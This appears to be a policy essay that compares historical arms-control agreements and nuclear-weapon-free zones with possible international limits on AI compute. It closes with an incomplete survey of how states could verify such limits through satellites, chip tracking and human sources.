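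The treaty's main gap was in smaller ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not the number a navy could have, so the powers began to compete in cruisers instead. They met again in 1927 without success. In London in 1930, they agreed on cruiser limits in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and also promised not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

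Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the system of ratios. Hull (1934) regretted the decision in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. According to a U.S. State Department telegram from the same month, Japan had a legal right to leave the naval treaty but had broken the Nine-Power Treaty.

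The political settlement failed five years before the limits on battleships expired. This is some evidence that an arms limit can survive without the settlement that came with it. But Japan could not lawfully have left much sooner. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice, which Japan gave two days before the deadline (the notice is reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). Japan also cheated on its naval commitments, so the treaty worked less well than its survival on paper suggests.

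Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in 1936 without Japan. It limited the guns of capital ships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The remaining parties could therefore respond to a holdout without abandoning the whole agreement. A compute cap could similarly rise by a set amount if an outsider exceeded it.

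### Armies and aircraft in the 1930s

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, tried to limit nearly every kind of weapon and produced no agreement. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to an army of 100,000 men, and Germany now demanded the same rights as other states. France would not give up its military superiority without a security guarantee, and proposed an international force under the League of Nations. Britain and the United States would not make the commitments France wanted. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks petered out the following year.

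France looks like a clear case of a state that needed a political settlement before it could disarm, but Coe and Vaynman put more weight on inspections. A country with conscription could quickly recall trained men to its army, and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Spies could not reliably tell peaceful activity from preparation for war, so France insisted on inspectors. Allied inspectors had already monitored Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought they had done so effectively.

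Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how few supplies its forces had. The minister in charge of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and France might have stopped believing that promise if it had learned of the shortages. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

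The documents that Coe and Vaynman cite show convincingly that governments feared inspection, but not that inspection would have saved the conference. Even perfect inspectors could not have reconciled France's wish to keep Germany weaker with Germany's demand for equality. The comparison with battleships has a related weakness. The main naval powers in 1922 were recent allies, while the hardest dispute over armies was between France and Germany, which had just fought each other.

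Coe and Vaynman also mention a ban on all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, which governments could have monitored without inspectors. But such a ban would have been ruinously expensive. The choice between limiting all AI chips and limiting only some training runs involves a less extreme version of the same trade-off.

### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958, the same year the Soviet Union issued the first of two ultimatums demanding that Western forces leave Berlin. They could not agree on how to police underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes when detected from a distance. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Agreeing on five would not have been enough, because they also disagreed about what inspectors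 would be able to do.

Instead, they left out underground tests. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments. This fits Coe and Vaynman's pattern, since the parties limited what they could monitor themselves and left out what required inspectors.

The treaty also had a political purpose. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that Soviet pressure on Berlin came largely from fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and try to change the borders of divided Europe. The test ban made it harder for any signatory to develop a first bomb. American and Soviet officials also came to an implicit understanding that West Germany would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons if Moscow left West Berlin alone. The United States reassured the West Germans by committing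 to keep a large force in their country.

The two superpowers had made their dispute over the status of Germany less dangerous but had not settled it, and they had come close to war over Cuba less than a year earlier. Those who think settlement must come first can point to the understanding on Germany, but it fell far short of resolving the Cold War.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that it might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

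France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so from its first bomb in October 1964 until 1980. The superpowers kept to the treaty anyway, probably because both could still test underground and neither outsider was about to overtake them. A partial compute agreement would be harder to sustain if its holdouts were only months behind its members.

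### Rivals limiting everyone else

China's first nuclear test worried Moscow as well as Washington. McNamara thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon acquire nuclear weapons: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. A nuclear-armed regional power could drag its patron into a war and would find it easier to resist pressure from either superpower.

NATO's nuclear arrangements were the obstacle to a treaty. The United States had been planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, partly to give West Germany a role in nuclear operations. According to Cameron, the United States and the Soviet Union compromised in the second half of 1966, after further evidence that India was moving towards a bomb. The United States quietly dropped the fleet, and West Germany got a permanent seat on a NATO nuclear planning committee.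 The Soviet Union stopped asking for wording that would have banned an existing arrangement under which allied forces trained to deliver American nuclear weapons.

The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. The nuclear powers promised only to pursue negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline or required cuts. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign. France and China, which the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, stayed outside for decades.

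The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War. They could cooperate despite their rivalry because the treaty hardly restricted either of them. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to keep large stocks of AI chips away from others than to limit their own. But such an agreement would leave the most advanced developers unrestricted, and other states might resent it. According to Cameron, both signatories and non-signatories of the NPT worried that the superpowers were starting to run the world together.

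### Missiles that satellites could count

The United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, but the talks failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I), which were the ABM Treaty on missile defence and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. By 1972 each government could count the other's missile silos through "national technical means", monitoring that needs no cooperation from the other side.

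Another explanation is the balance of forces. The United States was far ahead in 1964, so a freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. By the end of the decade, a huge Soviet building programme had nearly erased that lead. Cameron reports that Moscow then wanted talks partly to turn its new strength into prestige. Better satellites and a more even balance came at the same time, so comparing the two periods does not show which mattered more. If the balance mattered more, China may refuse a freeze on compute until it has closed much of the gap, however good the monitoring becomes.

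The Interim Agreement covered launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. It allowed the United States about 1,710 and the Soviet Union about 2,360. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. American officials expected the United States to have about 3,200 independently targetable warheads by the time the agreement expired in 1977. The United States also continued to develop a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a bomber.

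Critics of SALT I saw its omissions as its main failure, but Cameron thinks they helped make an agreement possible. President Nixon needed new weapons programmes to win over conservatives and the Defense Department. European allies also wanted assurance that the United States would still defend them, and an ally that lost confidence might build its own bomb. A compute agreement might need similar exceptions to win domestic support. Better algorithms could then increase what each permitted unit of compute could achieve, as multiple warheads did for each permitted missile.

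The ABM Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. American officials who wanted a complete ban argued that it would be easier to verify, because any test of a defensive missile would then be a violation. The Defense Department insisted on keeping the right to test, so the negotiators had to write technical definitions, including limits on the power of certain radars and on how each side could test its air-defence missiles. A ban makes violations easier to recognise, which complicates the earlier argument that a cap is easier to enforce.

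Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger first tried to make progress on missiles depend on Soviet help with political disputes, a policy known as linkage. They hoped that Moscow, in return for arms talks, would press North Vietnam to end the war on terms Washington could accept. Linkage produced little. By late 1970 the White House needed a diplomatic success, so it sped up the talks. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, but the Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign the arms agreements.

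The superpowers were therefore able to limit missiles while backing opposite sides in a war. But their most dangerous dispute, over Germany, had become calmer. Moscow had signed a treaty with West Germany on postwar borders in 1970, and the four occupying powers had reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971. Limits did not have to wait for every dispute to end, but nobody knows whether the two sides would have signed them during another Berlin crisis.

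### Afghanistan, cheating and the next treaty

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a second agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with a lower total to follow, and restricted missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the main limits, and they largely did until 1986.

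The political dispute prevented ratification but did not immediately end the restraint, perhaps because neither side had much to gain from exceeding the limits straight away. The episode suggests that two governments can keep to an informal limit even when one of them could not get a treaty through its legislature, which could matter a great deal for a US–China compute agreement.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use this period to argue that cheating need not end arms control. The Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and the ABM Treaty by building a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Egel and Vaynman say neither agreement collapsed as a result. That is right for the ABM Treaty but overstated for SALT II, because President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he stopped observing it in 1986.

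In 1987, despite the cheating, the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Moscow did not resolve the problem of the Krasnoyarsk radar until 1989. For the INF Treaty, this sequence does not fit the argument that Eric Edelman, a former American official, made in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence think tank, that the Soviet Union had to clean up its record before the arms agreements of that era could succeed.

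Satellites could not reliably track these small, mobile missiles, so the treaty needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of talks. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections at their own weapons plants either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

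Moscow's political leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. They concluded that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not help the United States win a war. This is good evidence that negotiators can redesign inspections to protect real secrets. It also shows why a government's claim that inspections would endanger its security does not prove that they would.

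The INF Treaty lasted more than thirty years, but only two rivals had agreed to its limits. By 2005 Russia was complaining that China, Pakistan and others could build missiles that it could not. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to join, but none did. Edelman, in the CSBA paper, dates Russia's decision to develop prohibited missiles to around 2008. The United States left in 2019, after years of complaints about Russian violations. Some American officials also wanted prohibited missiles for use against China, which by 2020 had more than 1,250 in that range. A US–China compute agreement could face the same problem if other countries became serious AI developers.

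### Iraq and the price of inspection

Coe and Vaynman's remaining historical test is Iraq, which the United Nations ordered to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

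Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and its intelligence service had placed agents among the inspectors. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' demands would endanger the regime. No level of access could both satisfy Washington and leave Saddam feeling safe.

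Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. That is doubtful, because removing Saddam was official American policy by 1998, so complete disarmament might not have ended the conflict. That policy also made him fear inspections. The case therefore gives some support to Gray's side, because the political dispute made inspections so dangerous. It is also a reason not to treat a refusal to open a data centre as proof that the owner is breaking an agreement.

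### What a signed treaty can prove

Egel and Vaynman conclude that states sign arms agreements in both tense and calm periods. Their main tense example is the INF Treaty, and their calm ones include SALT I, a 2002 US–Russian agreement and some agreements between India and Pakistan. This disproves the claim that arms control is possible only when relations are good, but it does not show how much relations matter. Suppose two rivals sign three agreements in thirty tense years and five in ten calm years. Both periods would include agreements, but the rivals would have signed them five times as often when relations were calm.

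To calculate the real rates, researchers would also have to count failed talks and talks that never began. These are much harder to find, because an official who decides that a proposal is hopeless may leave only a memo. Coe and Vaynman did study failures such as the 1964 freeze and the first INF round, but they chose their cases rather than sampling all negotiations.

Whether a period was tense can also be unclear. Egel and Vaynman say the INF Treaty came in the midst of tense relations, while Edelman, writing for CSBA, says the superpowers agreed to it as their dispute over Europe was receding. Both descriptions are partly right, since the talks began in one of the worst periods of the Cold War and ended under a Soviet leader who wanted better relations. Someone who labels the period after seeing the treaty can therefore choose the label that fits their theory of whether arms limits must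 wait for rivalry to ease.

A treaty may only record restraint that states wanted anyway. Edelman thinks arms control often ratified weapons programmes that officials wanted for other reasons. The ABM Treaty, for instance, ruled out missile defences that Congress was already reluctant to fund.

It is hard to tell whether the NPT kept its members from building nuclear weapons. Of the possible nuclear states on McNamara's list, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, although Israel has never admitted it. Japan, Australia, Sweden and West Germany joined and did not build them. The treaty may have held these four back, or they may have joined because they had already decided to do without the bomb, either on their own or because their American ally had persuaded them. A compute agreement whose first members had no plans to build large clusters would raise the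 same doubt.

The Washington Naval Treaty is stronger evidence that a limit changed behaviour, because the parties stopped work on ships they had already begun. Budget cuts might have stopped some of those ships anyway, but scrapping a half-built battleship is a bigger concession than promising not to start one. The parties also spent less on large warships for more than a decade while continuing to spend on other weapons.

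The same conference is also one of the better tests of Coe and Vaynman's theory. The American delegation ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. The same governments, with the same disputes, considered both aircraft and battleships at the conference, but of the two they limited only battleships.

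## History: regional zones and agreements that began without every power

The naval and missile treaties limited what weapons rivals could own, while other agreements keep weapons out of a particular region, whatever happens elsewhere. These regional zones are the closest precedent for a group of states that want to limit AI compute within their borders before the United States and China reach any agreement. One zone took effect decades before the most important states in its region joined.

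### How a zone works

Five treaties ban nuclear weapons from inhabited regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. They consist mainly of promises about territory. Under the Bangkok Treaty of 1995, which covers Southeast Asia, ten states may not develop, acquire or control nuclear weapons, or test or use them inside the zone. ASEAN, the region's association of states, adds in its account, *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, that members may not station or transport them either.

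The promises can also cover what a member does abroad. The Latin American treaty, as published by the South American nuclear inspection agency ABACC (2016), forbids members to encourage or authorise the making of nuclear weapons, or to take part in it, even indirectly. A member that kept nuclear weapons out of its own territory but helped another country build them would break the treaty.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that all five treaties rely for verification mainly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes worldwide. Four also created a regional organisation. None of these organisations has inspection powers that the IAEA lacks, so they add at most a second check and some local legitimacy.

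The members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone cannot by themselves prevent a nuclear attack from outside, so the treaties come with protocols, which are separate documents for outside powers to sign. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, under the Bangkok protocol the five recognised nuclear powers would promise to respect the treaty, not to help anyone violate it, and not to use nuclear weapons against its members or anywhere in the zone.

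### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty was the first agreement to exclude weapons from a whole region, a continent with no permanent inhabitants. Seven countries had claimed parts of it: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them, a position that the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) calls a "basis of claim". In 1952, during one of these disputes, Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British landing party at Hope Bay.

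Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, a year after the first Soviet ultimatum over Berlin. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, but allows armed forces to support scientific work there.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves existing territorial claims unchanged (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Soviet Union could therefore run a station on land that Australia claimed without gaining any right to it, and Australia could tolerate the station without weakening its claim.

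Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent. The treaty has no inspection agency, so each state with a vote in the treaty's meetings can appoint its own citizens as observers and only has to tell the other states their names. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, when the two governments could not agree to allow a few visits a year to check for underground nuclear tests.

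Such generous access was possible because the stations held few secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspectors would learn almost nothing that could help them win a war. The superpowers also had little military use for Antarctica, so Gray could fairly say that they gave up something neither wanted. That argument works less well for the claimants, who had cared enough about the land to use force. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the fighting did not spread into the treaty area. The treaty had 56 parties by 2023, and the seven claims are still unresolved.

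### Central Europe

Adam Rapacki, Poland's foreign minister, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in central Europe, a much more dangerous place. In October 1957 he told the UN General Assembly that Poland would not produce or station nuclear weapons if East and West Germany agreed not to either. Czechoslovakia joined the offer. A fuller version in February 1958 added ground and air inspections and a promise by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against the zone.

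Rapacki saw that the status of Germany might block the plan. West Germany did not recognise East Germany, and signing the same treaty would have looked like recognition. He therefore suggested that each government could make its own declaration instead.

This solved the legal problem but not the military one. NATO governments believed that the Soviet Union and its allies had far larger conventional forces in Europe, and they counted on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. In December 1957 NATO leaders had agreed in principle to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Rapacki's zone would have removed Western nuclear weapons from the front line, but Soviet missiles further east could still have reached the zone. The United States rejected the plan in May 1958.

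That November Rapacki proposed freezing nuclear weapons in the zone first and removing them later, together with cuts in conventional forces. The Western governments refused this version too. West Germany's leaders wanted reunification and opposed any arrangement that made the country's division look permanent.

Part of Rapacki's zone came about through the treaty of September 1990, which settled the status of a united Germany and bars nuclear weapons and foreign troops from the former East Germany. Here the settlement did come first, decades after the zone was originally proposed. This case is the best support in the history of zones for Gray's view, although it concerns a place where two armies faced each other and one of them relied on nuclear weapons.

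### Latin America

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded many Latin American governments that a superpower's weapons on their soil could make them targets. They opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in February 1967. According to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December by 82 votes to none, with 28 abstentions.

The negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should start. Some governments did not want to be bound until their neighbours and the nuclear powers were bound too. Others wanted to begin immediately. Article 28 of the original text accommodated both. It set four conditions for the treaty to take effect:

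- Every eligible state in the region had to ratify it.
- Outside countries with territories in the region had to ratify a protocol applying the ban there.
- All the nuclear powers had to ratify a second protocol, in which they promised to respect the zone.
- The members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

But any signatory could waive some or all of these conditions for itself, and the treaty then applied to it at once. Under the treaty text reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, no state can lose this right to waive. Mexico and El Salvador were the first to be bound, in 1968. NTI dates the treaty's entry into force to 25 April 1969, by which time eleven states had waived the conditions, enough to set up a regional agency.

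Article 4 of the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)* limited the zone to the territory of states already bound, so it grew as more states joined. A much larger area, including wide stretches of ocean, would be added once all four conditions were met. The early members could therefore start without first persuading the nuclear powers to accept restrictions at sea.

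The treaty also let some members ask to suspend their obligations if another country acquired nuclear weapons after the whole region had joined. Members could do this only if they had not waived the condition about nuclear powers, and the suspension would last until the new nuclear power ratified the protocol. A compute agreement could similarly let cautious states ratify a cap that would bind them only once the United States and China had accepted it. It could also let a party suspend its obligations if a new holdout passed an agreed level of compute.

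By January 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 states, but not for Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear industries. Argentina had signed but not ratified it. Brazil had ratified it but was not bound, because it had not waived the conditions for entry into force. Both accepted the treaty fully in 1994. Cuba signed in 1995 and ratified in October 2002, which completed the zone 35 years after the treaty opened for signature.

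For its first quarter century, the treaty mainly bound states that were not trying to build a bomb. Mexico's restraint in 1970 is weak evidence of whether the treaty would have restrained Brazil. Starting early still had some value, because Argentina and Brazil could later join a working treaty instead of negotiating a new one. Before those two joined, the members amended the treaty to leave special inspections to the IAEA, partly to protect industrial secrets.

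Cuba's decision is harder for Gray's side to explain. It joined while the American trade embargo was still in place and the United States still held the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Havana's two main complaints. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed Cuba's only likely supplier of nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by joining.

The outside powers also joined gradually, and by 1979 Britain, the United States, France, China and the Soviet Union had all ratified the protocol on respecting the zone. France and China made this narrow promise about one region in 1974, long before they were willing to join the global Non-Proliferation Treaty.

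### Argentina and Brazil

While they stayed outside Tlatelolco, Argentina and Brazil each built plants to enrich uranium. Such plants can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and neither country let the IAEA inspect its plants. The two had competed for influence in South America since independence, and in the 1970s they quarrelled over dams on the Paraná River, which flows from Brazil into Argentina.

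An agreement in October 1979 resolved the dispute over the dams. In May 1980 the two military governments signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Elected governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the presidents then began to visit each other's most sensitive sites. José Sarney of Brazil toured the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited a Brazilian one at Aramar in 1988. The visits showed that each government was willing to let the other in, though they could not establish how much uranium either plant had enriched.

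Formal inspection came last. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Under ABACC, each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December both countries also accepted IAEA inspections, through a joint agreement with ABACC. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

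The order of events supports the view that politics has to improve first. Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over dams before they signed a nuclear agreement, and inspectors arrived only after a decade of better relations. Yet the early steps, which began under military rule, helped build the trust that the later ones needed. Both countries also resented attempts by the nuclear powers to restrict their access to technology, and they had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. The United States and China have no such shared grievance, and their dispute over Taiwan is far more serious than the one over dams.

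Neighbours with modest AI programmes may be a better match. Two states in the same region could exchange inspectors at their largest data centres without waiting for a world agency, though they would still have to protect commercial secrets. In 2004, even after thirteen years of regular inspection, Brazil screened its centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides had to negotiate how much the inspectors could see.

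### Southeast Asia

The Bangkok Treaty entered into force in March 1997. A commission of foreign ministers supervises it and can refer a suspected violation to the IAEA or the UN Security Council. The treaty binds all ten original members, but none of the five nuclear powers has signed its protocol in nearly thirty years. ASEAN notes that this is the only nuclear-free zone whose protocol none of them has signed.

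One reason is that the zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and minerals. In the South China Sea the limits of these areas are disputed, because China's claims overlap with those of several members. The nuclear powers also worry about the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and they object to a rule against firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it, which would restrict even submarines passing through.

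ASEAN at first wanted all five powers to sign together without reservations. In July 2023 it agreed to explore letting any willing power sign alone if that power promised in writing to make no reservations. The change resembles Tlatelolco's waiver, except that it applies to the outside powers. China then looked likely to sign first. TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone* reported in July 2025 that Malaysia's foreign minister had said China would sign as soon as the documents were ready. Malaysian state media said that Russia had also agreed and that the United States was still reviewing the matter.

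The documents seem to have taken longer than expected. In the chair's statement from its May 2026 summit, ASEAN (2026) was still inviting any nuclear power that was ready to sign and talking to those with reservations. No signature had been reported by early December 2026.

A zone can therefore bind its members without outside consent. The treaty took effect without it, and no member has built a nuclear weapon. But the nuclear powers have made no promise about how they will act in the region. A compute zone could likewise restrict its members' data centres without permission from Washington or Beijing, but it could not control what American and Chinese companies offered from abroad.

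### When a dispute can be set aside

A dispute can be set aside only if doing so does not give one side a victory. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which froze territorial claims, worked because every claimant could accept the existing position. Freezing the German question was impossible because the Soviet Union wanted the division of Germany accepted, and a freeze would have given it much of what it sought.

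By that test, Taiwan is difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Washington and Beijing have lived with an ambiguous arrangement for decades, although Beijing does not accept it as permanent. A compute agreement could include a clause like Article IV, stating that no inspection or signature counts for or against any claim to the island. Beijing would reject a treaty that Taiwan signed as a state, so Taipei could open its chip factories to monitors through a separate declaration, much as Rapacki proposed for the two Germanies. Neither the clause nor the declaration would help if one government thought the agreement itself would weaken it in a war over Taiwan. NATO had a similar objection to the Rapacki Plan, which it thought would leave it weaker in a European war.

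Even an agreement that leaves territorial claims unresolved can take a long time to negotiate. ASEAN and China have been discussing rules of conduct for the South China Sea since before 2002, when they signed a non-binding declaration. CNA's *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) reported in November that the new code would manage incidents at sea without settling those claims. The Philippines had wanted to finish the code in 2026, but after nine rounds of talks that year, about a fifth of the text was not yet agreed.

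The value of the territory also matters. Governments easily agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica because they had little desire to put them there. A region with few large data centres could ban them as easily, but the ban would change very little. Even a zone that included every country except the United States and China would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

### Where the analogy fails

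A nuclear weapon has a physical location, so keeping it out of a regional zone removes at least one reason for an enemy to attack the zone's members. An AI model, however, is a file that people can use over the internet from almost anywhere. A model trained in Texas or Inner Mongolia could help someone attack a power grid in Jakarta even if Indonesia had no AI chips.

Renting compute abroad makes a regional limit even harder to enforce. If a group of states banned clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, a local developer could rent 10,000 in a neighbouring country outside the group. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would then take about 12 days, instead of 116 on 1,000 H100s. The developer could download the result, and every data centre in the zone would still pass inspection.

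The zone could close part of this gap by copying Tlatelolco's wider wording and forbidding its own companies to commission large training runs abroad. Enforcement would depend on business records and foreign cloud providers. Through a protocol, the zone might ask the United States and China to stop their providers from renting customers in the zone more than the capped amount of compute. That would cost the two governments little revenue if the region's developers were small, but it would give them a say in how far those developers could grow.

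A territorial ban would work better against foreigners who come to the zone for its chips, because the host country can inspect the buildings where Chinese developers, for example, rent them. Banning such rentals would be the nearest equivalent of a ban on stationing another country's missiles. But the customers could move to a host outside the zone, and Beijing might regard the ban as a disguised American export control. Members would also have to turn away investment, and ASEAN governments want more of it. HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* describes a digital trade agreement from November 2026 that aims to double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030.

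Inspection would also be harder to organise. The nuclear zones could use an existing inspectorate with trained staff and standard methods for measuring uranium. No comparable agency exists for chips, so the members of a compute zone would have to create one or, like Argentina and Brazil, inspect each other.

Parties to an AI compute agreement could not wait as long for holdouts as the Latin Americans did. Latin American states could wait decades for Argentina and Brazil to be bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco because building a bomb was slow and neither country finished one. If sales of AI computing power keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales would be nearly a hundred times larger by the time a holdout joined five years late, and a cap written at the start would probably make little sense.

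### Has anyone proposed a compute zone?

No government or regional organisation appears to have formally proposed a regional zone for AI compute, although a suggestion in a regional forum or little-known journal could easily have escaped notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical methods for enforcing limits, describes the main international proposals, including a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a worldwide "pause button". None of them is a regional zone, and the survey places them all at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

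Some AI proposals and rules partly resemble a regional zone. Agreements proposed for middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, would start without those two countries, but membership would depend on interest more than location. The European Union applies a compute threshold across its region, but a developer that crosses it may continue training, with extra duties.

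A global treaty would not necessarily rule out a regional zone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the right of any group of states to ban nuclear weapons from their own territories. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, has a similar clause that would let a group of states regulate AI systems below the worldwide limits. A region could therefore adopt a lower cap first and keep it if a global agreement followed.

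## Technical studies: what distrustful states can verify

Before governments agree to limit AI chips, they will want to know how they could detect cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks. Monitors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and make sure that known chips are not doing forbidden work. If monitors could reliably track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

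Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already being monitored and less on hidden or new ones. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably use unmonitored chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would declare most of their chips when they joined, so a search would look for the undeclared ones. Epoch AI has tried a similar search using only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located facilities holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper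 limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellites can find large data centres because chips turn electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of around 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

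The best public test of this method is small. An automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The boundary also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, and think a state could probably hide many separate clusters of 5,000 chips and that looking for data centres may work only for those with more than 50,000.

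Electricity records could narrow the search, but utilities would have to share them, and a steady 10-megawatt load could also belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Chips are also getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw only about 1 megawatt and be as hard to spot as 1,000 H100s are now.

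People may notice violations that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three almost immediately. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so a small secret project in an authoritarian state would be the hardest case.

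### Tracking new chips

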